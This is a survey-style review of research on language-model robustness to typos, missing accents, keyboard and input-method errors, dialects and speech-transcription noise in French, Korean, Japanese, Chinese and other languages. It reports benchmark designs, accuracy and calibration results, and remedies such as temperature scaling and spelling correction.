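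Calibration error measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A tester sorts the answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. When a well-calibrated model's confidence is 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. A model can be well calibrated without being accurate, for example if it always guesses and reports its odds of guessing correctly.

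### A French benchmark from start to finish

*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) uses most of these measures. The benchmark has seven multiple-choice tasks in French: rating product reviews, inference, reading comprehension, choosing a plausible continuation, mathematics, moral judgement, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For each task, the team took 200 questions for each of three kinds of change: removing apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), removing accents ("ecole" for "école"), and replacing letters with their neighbours on the French AZERTY keyboard.

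Each question has an original version, a lightly altered one and a more heavily altered one. This makes 4,200 triplets, or 12,600 inputs. The heavy version alters about 10% of the words for accents and typos, and 5% for apostrophes, because fewer French words have an apostrophe to remove. The light version alters half as many. The heavy version keeps every edit of the light one and adds at least one more, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on whether the heavy version happened to alter different words.

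The program does not change numbers or mathematical commands. It never removes the accent from "où" ("where"), since "ou" means "or", and never turns "d'eux" ("of them") into "deux" ("two"). It also rejects typos that produce another common word. French writers make some of these errors, so the benchmark's errors are milder than those in real writing.

Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro, checked whether each altered question still had the same answer. Three people then reviewed 26 triplets for which Gemini had reported a problem or given no valid verdict, and another 210 chosen at random. They were unanimous on 98% of the altered versions in the random sample, and the team replaced four triplets in all. This is reassuring, though the two models alone checked about 94% of the benchmark.

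Yu and colleagues tested six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all small by current standards. They computed the probability of each answer label and took the most probable one as the model's answer. This method provides the probabilities needed for the Brier score but does not let the model reason before answering. They set aside 840 triplets for calibration and tested on the other 3,360. The table shows results for the heavily altered versions, before and after the two remedies the team tried.

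| Model | Accuracy: clean | Altered | Altered, then corrected | Brier: clean | Altered | Altered, calibrated | Altered, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.96% | 72.17% | 73.10% | 0.370 | 0.388 | 0.384 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.39% | 77.08% | 77.86% | 0.314 | 0.323 | 0.317 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.65% | 79.97% | 80.30% | 0.276 | 0.289 | 0.287 | 0.279 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.41% | 61.07% | 61.70% | 0.597 | 0.608 | 0.516 | 0.512 |
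| Gemma-3-12B | 75.86% | 74.70% | 74.91% | 0.394 | 0.407 | 0.351 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.66% | 78.04% | 78.27% | 0.368 | 0.379 | 0.323 | 0.316 |

Accuracy fell by 0.63 to 1.79 points. Keyboard typos reduced it the most, by 0.89 to 4.02 points when counted separately. The Brier score worsened for every model, but not always in proportion to the drop in accuracy. Qwen3-32B lost about half as much accuracy as Qwen3-14B, but its Brier score rose more.

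Pairing each altered question with its original makes small losses detectable. On the heavily altered questions, Qwen3-14B turned 90 right answers into wrong ones and 46 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of 44 answers or 1.31 points. Because only those 136 questions affect the difference, the margin of error is about ±0.7 points. With two unrelated sets of questions of the same size, it would be about ±2 points, too large to detect this loss.

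The team estimated its margins of error with a paired bootstrap. It drew 10,000 random samples from its questions, with repetition, and recalculated the loss for each sample. It kept questions about the same passage together, since one confusing passage can cause several wrong answers. Each question had its own random edits, so the samples also reflect much of the chance variation in where the edits fell.

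The team then made the test stricter because some of the 48 comparisons would look significant by chance. After this correction, only the accuracy losses of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B at high intensity remained significant. The Brier scores of all three Qwen models worsened significantly at high intensity. None of the changes in the Gemma models was significant. However, all 12 accuracy differences were losses, so the effect is probably real but small.

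Flips, or changed answers, show more instability than the accuracy figures do. Gemma-3-4B lost 1.34 points of accuracy, almost the same as Qwen3-14B, but it changed its answer on 11.5% of the questions, compared with 4.9% for Qwen3-14B. Most harmful flips occurred where the model had only slightly favored the right answer. Depending on the model, 63% to 94% of them came from the quarter of its right answers with the narrowest lead over the second option.

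Calibration error hardly reflected the damage. For Qwen3-14B, it even improved slightly, from 6.5% to 6.0%. But because it is a single figure for all confidence bands, it hid a change within one of them. Among answers given with 40% to 50% confidence, the model's accuracy fell from 51% to 34%, while its average confidence stayed near 46%.

The first remedy, temperature scaling, adjusts the model's probabilities. If *s* is the model's score for an option, the option's new probability is exp(*s*/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*s*/*T*) over all options. A temperature *T* above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. Scaling doesn't change the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same. Yu and colleagues chose one temperature per model using only clean questions, and those temperatures also reduced calibration error on altered questions. At high intensity,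 the error fell from 16.6% to 3.1% for Gemma-3-27B and from 5.6% to 2.4% for Qwen3-8B.

These gains come mostly from correcting overconfidence that existed before the text was altered, rather than the effect of typos. Gemma-3-27B was already badly overconfident on clean text, with a calibration error of 16.4%. The alterations raised its Brier score by 0.011, and calibration then lowered it by 0.056. Qwen3-8B was better calibrated to begin with. The alterations raised its Brier score by 0.018, and calibration lowered it by only 0.004.

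The second remedy corrects the input with LanguageTool, a grammar and spelling checker. At high intensity, this recovered 0.21 to 0.92 points of accuracy. Qwen3-8B regained about half of what it had lost, and Gemma-3-12B less than a fifth. The corrections fixed 83 of Qwen3-8B's answers but made 52 others wrong. On clean text they changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points, so leaving the checker on does little harm. However, the team accepted only corrections that restored an apostrophe, an accent or a neighbouring key, which are the same kinds of errors it had inserted. Correction would probably work less well if the kinds of errors were not known in advance.

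Using both remedies gave the lowest Brier score for every model at both intensities. Qwen3-8B gained little from calibration alone, but with both remedies it scored 0.374, close to its score of 0.370 on clean text.

### Speech, dialect and real posts

Tests that use speech recognition often don't require the transcript to still support the right answer. *VākQA* (2026) uses spoken questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, and compares a model's answers to correct transcripts with its answers to automatic ones. The automatic transcripts made 11.9% of the answers worse and 4.8% better. In one case, the software replaced the word for ringworm with a similar-sounding one, and the model answered "heat" instead of "fungus". The French benchmark's rules would exclude that question because the text no longer supports the answer. There is reason to keep it in a speech test, since a real user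 would encounter the same failure, but the result then measures the whole system, not just the language model's tolerance of errors.

Speech tests also tend to measure noise after the fact, as the share of words the software got wrong. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (2026) does this for each question, using English in four accents. For questions in a Nigerian accent, answers hardly ever got worse when less than 5% of the words were wrong. When more than 20% were wrong, 25% to 38% of answers got worse, depending on how the system searched for information. Typo tests could also group questions by error rate, which would help where the achieved rate differs between languages. But the same error rate may not always do the same harm. In *Lost in Speech* (2026), a trilingual test, two kinds of model lost more performance at detecting false statements in languages with more recognition errors,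 while a third showed no consistent pattern.

A dialect test depends heavily on who writes the altered text. People from six regions wrote the Vietnamese versions. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a test of email assistants, instead uses grammatical rules to produce varieties of English, with dialect features at the highest density on record. It describes this as a deliberate worst case, so the resulting losses are a poor guide to those for an average speaker.

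Real users may also combine several kinds of variation. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) tests models on clean English, learner-style English, English with typos, and learner-style English with typos. The fourth version can show whether the two kinds of noise do more harm together than separately, which the French benchmark does not test. The study also treats MulTypo's 70% setting as a stress test, because so many errors may remove information that the model needs.

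Some translation tests start from real noisy text and produce the clean version by hand. For *RoCS-MT*, Bawden and Sagot (2023) selected non-standard English comments from Reddit and wrote a standard version of each. Professional translators then translated them into French, German, Czech, Ukrainian and Russian. Only the English side is noisy, so the test compares target languages rather than the languages users type in. Their follow-up, *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025*, relabels the non-standard passages by type and adds alternative translations for different genders of speaker.

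The translation contest at WMT (2025), an annual conference, gave systems more context by supplying the original video with each speech transcript and a screenshot with each social media post. A system that can use the video or screenshot may recover information lost in the text.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a correct translation of informal text. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared four datasets' instructions for human translators. They identified 12 non-standard features, such as slang and repeated letters, and five ways of handling them: standardising them, copying them, replacing them with equivalents in the target language, omitting them or censoring them. A system that translates "sooo good" into standard French may therefore match one dataset's reference translation but not another's, even if it gets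 the meaning right.

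## Typing errors in Korean, Japanese and Chinese

Programs that simulate typos by swapping or replacing letters assume that each key produces one character. In Korean, Japanese and Chinese, software called an input method converts keystrokes into text. One wrong key can change a whole syllable or word, and the right keys can still produce the wrong word. MulTypo does not cover Chinese for this reason, and Zhao and colleagues suggest simulating mistyped sounds and wrongly chosen characters instead.

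### Errors inside Korean syllables

Korean is written with an alphabet whose letters, called jamo, are grouped into syllable blocks. To write 감 (*gam*), a typist presses the keys for ㄱ (*g*), ㅏ (*a*) and ㅁ (*m*), and the input method joins them into a block, which computers normally store as a single character. A program that swaps neighbouring characters would therefore swap whole syllables, turning 감기 (*gamgi*, "a cold") into 기감, which no single typing slip produces.

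Real typing errors happen inside the syllable block. If the typist misses the ㅁ, 감기 becomes 가기 (*gagi*, "going"), a correctly formed but wrong word. If the letters are typed out of order, the block can break into separate letters, as in ㄱㅁㅏ기.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, measured how such errors affect models' performance on 35,030 multiple-choice questions from Korean examinations. They introduced one type of error at a time, at five rates from 5% to 25% of the syllables in each question, or of the spaces when the error was a missing space. They left the four answer options unchanged. They tested SK Telecom's A.X 3.1 Light, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and two sizes of LG's EXAONE 3.5, all with fewer than eight billion parameters.

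The table shows the average loss in percentage points over the five rates. The last column gives each type's share of the keyboard errors in a large collection of real Korean errors. An error can count under several types, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Error | EXAONE-2.4B | EXAONE-7.8B | A.X Light | Qwen3-4B | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 39.5% |
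| Missing final consonant | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 19.6% |
| Repeated letter | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 12.9% |
| Missing space | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.5% |
| Swapped letters | 3.5 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.9% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the rate rose. At the 25% rate, EXAONE-7.8B lost the most, dropping 10.0 points from its score of 47.2% on clean questions. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model lost 45% of its score above chance.

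Missing spaces did almost no harm. Lee and Lee suggest that the tokenisers still recover many of the word boundaries. Repeated letters also did fairly little harm. They add a loose letter but leave the original syllable whole. The damage seems to come more from losing part of a syllable than from the text looking odd.

The larger EXAONE model lost more points than the smaller one on every type of error, but it also started from a higher score. As a share of the score above chance, both lost about the same except on swapped letters, where the larger model lost 26% and the smaller one 21%. Lee and Lee conclude that size does not protect against these errors. They also tested two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, and letter errors again did more harm than missing spaces. Larger models therefore still have the problem, but comparing one pair of related models is not enough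 to tell whether size reduces it.

Swapped letters probably do less damage in real typing than these figures suggest. The program prints the letters of the damaged syllable separately, whereas a real input method would keep combining them into syllables. For example, typing ㄱ, ㅁ, ㅏ produces ㄱ마, with only one loose letter. Swaps are also the rarest of the five error types, while spacing errors, which do the least damage, are the most common.

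A model that reads individual letters (jamo) copes better with some of these errors than one that reads larger units. *KOMBO* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared small Korean models on an inference test. Its model, which builds each syllable from its letters, and the best subword model both scored 73.8% on clean text. At a typo rate of 40%, wrong neighbouring keys lowered the letter-based model's score to 68.1% and the subword model's to 62.1%. But swapped or missing letters lowered both scores to about 54% or 55%.

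### Why the grammar corrector failed

Running a corrector on the text before it reaches the model can leave errors in place or change the meaning. Lee and Lee tried this with KoGEC, a Korean grammar corrector built on a translation model. One question asked which description of stock dividends was incorrect. Missing final consonants had turned 설명 ("description") into 서명 ("signature") and damaged several other words, but KoGEC left the question unchanged. Another question, about accounting information, had many broken syllable blocks. KoGEC rewrote it in fluent Korean but dropped the word "accounting", so the model received a question about information in general.

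Correction with KoGEC lowered accuracy in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and letter error. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 0.5. But KoGEC is meant for ordinary grammar and spelling, and the study tried no other corrector, so this is evidence against one tool, not against correction in general. Warning the models that a question might contain typos changed accuracy on questions with letter errors by at most 1.1 points, in either direction.

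### Detecting typos inside the model

Each layer of a language model computes a vector for every token in a text. Lee and Lee used the last token's vector to detect whether a question contained typos. They first looked for the layer at which the vectors of clean and damaged questions were furthest apart, relative to the spread within each group. They then trained a logistic regression classifier, which multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. They trained it on only 176 general-knowledge questions from a different benchmark, along with damaged versions of them.

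Typos shifted the vectors in a similar direction whether or not the model answered correctly, so the classifier is not just detecting questions that are hard for the model.

To test the detector on unseen noise types, Lee and Lee trained it on three of the four letter errors and tested it on the fourth, using the examination questions. They measured its success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen damaged question higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The average over the four left-out types ranged from 0.905 for Qwen3-4B to 0.943 for A.X Light. Light damage was harder to detect, with averages between 0.79 and 0.85 when 5% of syllables were altered.

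However, each error type left out of training resembled one that the detector had trained on. Repeated and swapped letters both leave loose letters in the text, while wrong keys and missing consonants often produce valid syllables. Only missing spaces differ from the rest, and Lee and Lee excluded them from this test because they left only a weak trace in the vectors.

Lee and Lee use the detector to decide when the model should reason step by step, in a method they call Typo-Aware Chain-of-Thought. If the probability of a typo exceeds a threshold, the model reasons before it answers, using up to 1,024 tokens. Otherwise it answers directly, in at most eight. The detector does not repair the question or the model's representation of it, so detecting an unseen error does not guarantee a correct answer. The table compares this method with always answering directly and always reasoning. The typo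 columns average the results for the four types of letter error over all five rates.

| Model | Clean: direct | Always reasoning | Switch | Typos: direct | Always reasoning | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-2.4B | 41.9% | 45.2% | 42.6% | 39.3% | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| EXAONE-7.8B | 47.2% | 49.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% | 46.6% | 46.2% |
| A.X Light | 49.5% | 57.1% | 49.6% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 50.6% |
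| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 53.7% | 50.6% | 47.2% | 48.5% | 48.0% |

The switch produced about 37% fewer output tokens than constant reasoning on average (26% to 49% depending on the model) and kept most of the accuracy that reasoning gained on damaged questions. On 8,011 Korean mathematics problems, where reasoning matters more, it scored 3.3 to 8.8 points higher than direct answers.

Reasoning can help a model repair a question before answering it. When Qwen3-4B directly answered a badly garbled question about computer equipment, it picked the wrong option. With reasoning, it first rewrote the question in clean Korean and then correctly picked the plotter as the only option that was not an input device. But reasoning helped just as much on clean questions, so it did not generally narrow the gap that typos cause, which grew in three of the four models. For A.X Light, typos cost 2.9 points when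 it answered directly and 4.3 when it always reasoned. Most of the benefit therefore comes from reasoning improving answers to exam questions in general. The switch even gave A.X Light a slightly higher score on damaged questions than on clean ones, because it left reasoning off for the clean ones.

Lee and Lee tested whether the detector itself helps by comparing it with a switch that turned on reasoning for the same number of randomly chosen questions. They used the 7,311 questions that all four models answered correctly when the text was clean. At the 5% rate, the two switches performed almost equally. At 25%, the detector did better by 0.8 to 2.3 points. This advantage is small, and only people who run a model themselves can use it, because commercial services do not normally expose the internal vectors.

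### Wrong keys and wrong words in Japanese

Most people type Japanese by spelling its sounds in Latin letters. The input method turns the letters into *kana*, which stand for syllables, and offers *kanji* (characters of Chinese origin) with the same reading. The typist can press a wrong key or accept a wrong conversion.

Wrong conversions are very common in real text. *Building a Japanese Typo Dataset from Wikipedia's Revision History* (Tanaka, Murawaki and colleagues, 2020) extracted 526,694 corrections, and 46% of them replaced a wrong conversion, although the filtering was looser for this type. Counting changed characters is little use for finding these errors, because two words can sound the same but share no characters, as with 貼り付け ("paste") and 磔 ("crucifixion"). Tanaka and colleagues did not collect swapped characters because they seldom saw any.

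Some wrong conversions survive professional proofreading. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) found 23 of them in 234 correction notices from the newspaper Nikkei, most often in people's names. The surname Honda, for example, can be written 本田 or 本多.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on 384 multiple-choice questions, 128 from each of three benchmarks. The study altered about 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question and left the answer options unchanged. Average accuracy on the original questions was 60.9%.

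| Error | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped keys | "sanak" for "sanka" (参加, "participation") | 56.2% |
| Wrong key | "hango" for "tango" (単語, "word") | 54.2% |
| Wrong homophone | 酸化 ("oxidation") for 参加, both "sanka" | 60.5% |
| English typed in Japanese mode | みねcらft for "minecraft" | 60.9% |
| Wide characters | ＡＩ for AI | 61.0% |

Wrong-key errors did the most harm, particularly on common-sense questions, where average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 73.0%. Homophone errors had little effect. In one question, "currently" became "original sin", and a model still answered correctly, presumably because the rest of the sentence made the meaning clear.

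Both results need some caution because the small effects may partly reflect how few errors there were. The homophone rule changes only words on a fixed list, and the last two rules change only Latin letters and digits. Mibayashi and Ohshima write that every question received at least one typo, but these rules cannot change a question that contains no eligible text. One model, Swallow-8B, scored exactly 93.8% on the clean common-sense questions and in all three of these conditions.

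The wrong-key results have the opposite problem. For "hango", the program produced 派n後, which is gibberish, while an ordinary input method would convert the same keys to はんご and could offer 反語 ("irony"), a real but wrong word. A typist would be more likely to notice and correct the gibberish. The homophone results suggest that a model might cope better with a plausible wrong word, but the study does not test real words produced by wrong keys.

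### Chinese text retyped by people

Chinese typists mostly use pinyin, which spells the sounds of Mandarin in Latin letters. Modern input methods rank the possible words by context and silently correct some mistyped pinyin, so the errors that remain tend to look plausible. Hu, Meng and Zhou (2022) checked 40,000 sentences from the social network Weibo for *CSCD-NS*. More than 97% of the errors sounded the same or nearly the same as the intended text, and 49.4% were valid words. According to *GUIDE* (2026), a study of search-query correction, people whose regional accent merges *n* with *l*, or *z* with *zh*, also confuse these sounds when they type pinyin.

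In *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had people retype existing test questions instead of simulating errors. Three people typed each sentence, each with a different input method. They had to type at least about 40 characters a minute and could not correct mistakes. About 18% of the characters were wrong, so the benchmark represents hasty typing. In a sample of 240 sentences, 56% of the errors came from choosing the wrong word after typing the right pinyin, and 44% came from typing the wrong pinyin. One typist entered only the initials "yjl" for "do one's best" and got "drug dosage".

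Judges found these errors more plausible than randomly substituted sound-alikes 87.5% of the time. Other people read the sentences aloud in their regional accents for a speech version. The table shows results for systems that are now several generations old. For paraphrases, it gives accuracy on sentence pairs with the same meaning and on pairs with different meanings.

| Task | Clean | Retyped | Spoken |
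|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 69.8% | 60.8% | 56.0% |
| Paraphrases: same meaning | 78.9% | 42.8% | 27.8% |
| Paraphrases: different meaning | 65.8% | 81.9% | 87.8% |
| Database queries | 44.9% | 28.9% | 33.4% |
| Translation into English (BLEU) | 23.2 | 16.4 | 16.7 |

The model improved on pairs with different meanings because it answered "different" more often, not because it was robust to the errors. It had learned to treat shared words as evidence of a paraphrase, and the errors left fewer of them. A single accuracy figure for all pairs would have hidden much of this change.

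The remedies helped on some tasks and not on others. Si and colleagues doubled the training data by adding copies in which random sound-alikes replaced some of the text. This raised accuracy on retyped paraphrases with the same meaning from 42.8% to 48.3%, but lowered it on retyped reading comprehension questions from 60.8% to 53.0%. Accuracy on clean reading comprehension questions fell further, from 69.8% to 59.3%. A commercial spelling corrector slightly improved translation and database queries, did not help reading comprehension and worsened paraphrase recognition.

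Changing the tokeniser made the noise training more useful. A model whose tokeniser encodes characters by their pinyin receives much the same input for two words that sound alike. Noise training raised the share of the retyped paraphrases it recognised from 50.9% to 54.2%, while the share for a comparable model with ordinary tokens went from 49.6% to 49.4%.

### What a multilingual test would need

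A test that covers these languages should put errors into the keystrokes and then run the keystrokes through an input method. Hu, Meng and Zhou did this for Chinese with a program that gives Google's input method the correct text up to a chosen word, followed by the right or slightly wrong pinyin for that word, and accepts one of the wrong suggestions. A language model then filters out sentences that still look correct. The same approach could turn a mistyped Japanese "hango" into a real word and a mistyped Korean ㄱㅁㅏ into ㄱ마.

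The usual typo rate, measured per word or per character, does not work well here either, because Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words and one wrong key can alter several characters. A tester could set the rate per keystroke and also report how much of the final text changed.

An average over error types needs to weight each type by how often it occurs in real typing. If a Korean test counted the five types equally, swapped letters would have at least five times the weight they have among real keyboard errors, and missing spaces would have only about half of theirs. The test would overstate the harm from everyday typing. Weights from one language would not suit another, since wrong conversions are common in Japanese and Chinese but do not arise in ordinary Korean typing.

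## What tests across languages have found

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models in twelve languages, none of which needs an input method like those for Chinese or Japanese. The models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) and OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion). Gemma and Qwen were trained on text in many languages, while OLMo was trained mostly on English. The researchers used MulTypo to add keyboard slips to five sets of questions at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, then compared the scores with those on clean text.

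### Mathematics suffers most

Scores fell in every task as the typos increased, but some fell much faster than others. At a typo rate of 10%, Qwen's inference score hardly changed, while its reading comprehension score fell from just over 50% to about 45%. Its school arithmetic score fell from about 40% on clean text to 27% at a typo rate of 70%.

Models probably look more robust on the inference task than they are, because some of their answers are right by chance. OLMo lost less than ten points on it even at the 70% noise rate, but OLMo has little ability in most of the languages, so its score could not fall far.

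Arithmetic problems are fragile because they usually state each fact only once. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added an irrelevant sentence to English problems. Swapping letters in the relevant text lowered the scores of four small open models by 21.0 points on average, compared with 2.5 points for swaps in the irrelevant sentence. In another experiment, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong when a swap changed a number, compared with 33% when it did not. MulTypo does not change numbers, so the arithmetic losses that Zhao and colleagues measured must come from typos in other words, perhaps those that describe how to use the numbers.

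A limit on answer length may have exaggerated these losses. Zhao and colleagues asked for step-by-step solutions but allowed only 200 tokens for each. A model that needs more steps to work through a garbled question could run out of tokens before it reaches the answer. The limit is also tighter in languages whose words take more tokens, so it may have widened the gaps between languages.

The Qwen3 models were also tested on the harder AIME competition problems in English, German, French, Russian and Bengali. At the higher typo rates, performance fell most in Russian and especially Bengali. The largest model was the most robust, though the test is too small to support fine distinctions.

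### Do larger models cope better?

The table shows how much the instruction-tuned models' scores fell at the 10% typo rate, averaged over tasks and languages. The first figure is the relative drop, and the figure in brackets is the drop in points.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
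| Qwen | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

The relative drop in score gets smaller as model size increases for Gemma and OLMo, but shows no trend for Qwen. The largest Gemma model lost about as many points as the smallest, but its relative drop is smaller because it scored much higher on clean text (61 versus 24).

That is still a real advantage. Some of the small model's 24 points come from guessing, so losing 2.4 of them is serious. Zhao and colleagues write that larger models are more robust but also that size does not guarantee robustness, and their figures give some support to both statements.

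The French benchmark of Yu and colleagues extends the comparison to models with 32 billion parameters. On the more heavily altered questions, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models lost fewer points with each increase in size, and the largest in each family lost less than half as many as the smallest. The differences between neighbouring sizes could be due to chance, but both families show the same trend, and here it holds in points as well as percentages.

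### Which languages lose most

Eight languages appear in at least three of the five test sets. The table shows their relative drops at the 10% typo rate. A minus sign means the score rose.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo | Tasks not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | – |
| German | 1.5% | 4.0% | 6.4% | – |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% | – |
| Greek | −0.2% | 6.5% | 5.1% | Arithmetic, exam questions |
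| Arabic | 9.7% | 5.5% | 6.9% | – |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% | – |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% | Exam questions |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% | Inference |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages with plenty of training data and a familiar script, usually Latin. They write that English is consistently among the most robust languages, which is true of Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen lost less in French, German, Russian and Arabic than in English. Typos do not make questions easier, so Gemma's gain in English is presumably chance, which suggests that differences of two or three points in this table mean little.

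The fairest comparison is among the five languages that have all five tasks. Gemma lost at most 2.8% in English, German and French, but more than 9% in Arabic and Hindi. OLMo's losses follow the same order, with smaller gaps. Qwen's loss was clearly larger only in Hindi. Text length probably explains little of Hindi's larger losses, since its inference texts have only about 15% more words than the English ones.

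The amount of training data doesn't easily explain Gemma's result in Russian. Russian is one of the best-represented languages on the web, far ahead of Greek, yet Gemma lost 11.9% in Russian and nothing in Greek. Greek has no arithmetic test, which makes its result look better, but this can't explain the whole gap. If the tasks count equally, Gemma lost about 27 points in total over the four Russian tasks. Arithmetic would have to account for nearly all of that loss to explain the gap, but Gemma's average arithmetic loss across languages was only about 15 points, even at the 40% rate.

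Script does not explain the difference either, because neither language uses Latin letters. OLMo's results do little to help explain it. The model lost 15.8% in Russian and 5.9% in Bengali, but its score on clean text in Bengali was just 20.3, and it could have got much of that by guessing.

Tokenisation remains a possible cause. Qwen answered the same Russian questions and lost only 4.7%, so the difference probably lies in the models rather than in Russian. Their tokenisers may split misspelled Russian words differently, but their training data also differ. Zhao and colleagues did not count how many tokens the typos changed in each language, which would be the obvious test.

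Other studies show that small edits can badly disrupt tokenisation, but they don't show that this explains differences between languages. *SuTRA* (2026), which proposes a tokeniser for Indian languages, measured how much a word's splits overlap before and after a typo or a change of ending. Ordinary byte-pair encoding scored 0.39 in Hindi, 0.32 in Gujarati and 0.31 in Marathi, where 1 means identical splits. There are no figures for English or Russian to compare these with.

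A tokeniser that suits a language is not necessarily more robust in it. Altıntaş and colleagues compared models that differed only in their tokenisers, and the one using TokenMonster had the smallest average loss outside English, even though TokenMonster's vocabulary comes entirely from English text. TokenMonster cuts other languages into very small pieces, so a typo may disrupt the tokenisation less. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) found that the usual measures of a tokeniser correlate with performance on some tasks for some models, but not reliably across tasks, languages and model families. That finding concerns general performance rather than typos, but it is a reason to distrust an explanation based on one language and two or three models.

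Translation gives some further evidence that typos do less harm in English. All three model families handled typos in the source text better when translating from English than when translating into it. The difference was clearest for languages such as Armenian and Georgian. However, the two directions are scored against reference translations in different languages, so losses in points are not strictly comparable.

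### More examples and instruction tuning

Showing a model more solved examples did not make it more robust, even when the examples included misspelled questions. Zhao and colleagues normally put three examples in each prompt, but also tried none, one and five. Gemma and Qwen improved with up to three examples, but the gap between their scores on clean and noisy input hardly changed. OLMo did not improve and sometimes got worse.

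The paper's abstract also warns that instruction tuning may make models more brittle. Its evidence is that tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions. On arithmetic, for instance, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% at the 40% typo rate, a loss of 15 points, or 31% of the clean score. A hypothetical base model that fell from 30% to 20% would lose fewer points (10) but a larger share of its score (33%). The absolute losses therefore show that tuning does not remove the problem, but they are not enough to establish that it makes models more brittle.

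### Results with real misspellings

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested nine older models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them on clean examples of inference, identifying the purpose of a voice command, and finding the names of people, places and organisations. The inference and voice-command tests used WikiTypo misspellings, and the name test used simulated keyboard errors. The languages were English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish, but the name test did not include Hindi, and Falcon and BLOOM did not support every language.

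The table gives the average loss in points, in order of model size. The third column shows the inference loss divided by the model's clean score above chance.

| Model | Inference | Share above chance | Names | Intent | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (0.2 billion) | 6.5 | 14.8% | 3.9 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| XLM-R (0.3 billion) | 6.1 | 13.2% | 3.4 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| mT5 (0.3 billion) | 4.5 | 12.5% | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
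| mT5 (0.6 billion) | 5.9 | 12.7% | 2.2 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| mT5 (1.2 billion) | 5.5 | 10.9% | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| mT5 (3.7 billion) | 5.1 | 9.8% | 2.6 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Falcon (7 billion) | 5.7 | 10.6% | 4.7 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| BLOOM (7 billion) | 5.4 | 10.4% | 8.3 | 0.6 | 4.3 |
| mT5 (13 billion) | 4.4 | 8.1% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Inference was the most robust task in the MulTypo study, but noise hurt it most here, partly because its texts are about three times as long as those in the other two tasks and so contained more errors. The intent task was also very easy. Models scored 98% or 99% on clean commands, and most commands stay recognisable with a word misspelled. Even so, mBERT's error rate on this task rose by more than half, from 1.3% to 2.0%.

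Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues call the largest mT5 model the most robust and the smallest the most vulnerable, but in their own averages the smallest lost fewer points than every other version except the largest. The smallest also had the lowest scores on clean text, so it had fewer points to lose. As a share of the inference score above chance, the loss falls from about 12.5% for the two smallest versions to 8.1% for the largest. As in the Gemma study, model size makes little consistent difference to the number of points lost, but larger models usually lose a smaller share of their score.

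The same caution applies to the claim that mT5 is more robust than other kinds of model. When labelling names, the 13-billion-parameter version of mT5 lost 1.9 points and mBERT lost 3.9, but mT5 scored only 45 on clean text while mBERT scored 90, so both lost 4.3% of their scores. BLOOM lost 14% and Falcon 9%, so they were less robust at this task even relative to their clean scores. The team suggests that a model trained only to predict the next word is less suited to labelling names than one trained to fill gaps in a text.

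English was the least robust language for most models, the opposite of the MulTypo result. Every model tested on both languages lost fewer points on inference in Turkish than in English, although mT5 was trained on nearly 40 times as much English text as Turkish. Much of this is probably due to the misspellings, because the English test contained about twice as many altered verbs as the German, French or Spanish one, and changing a verb is more likely to change the meaning.

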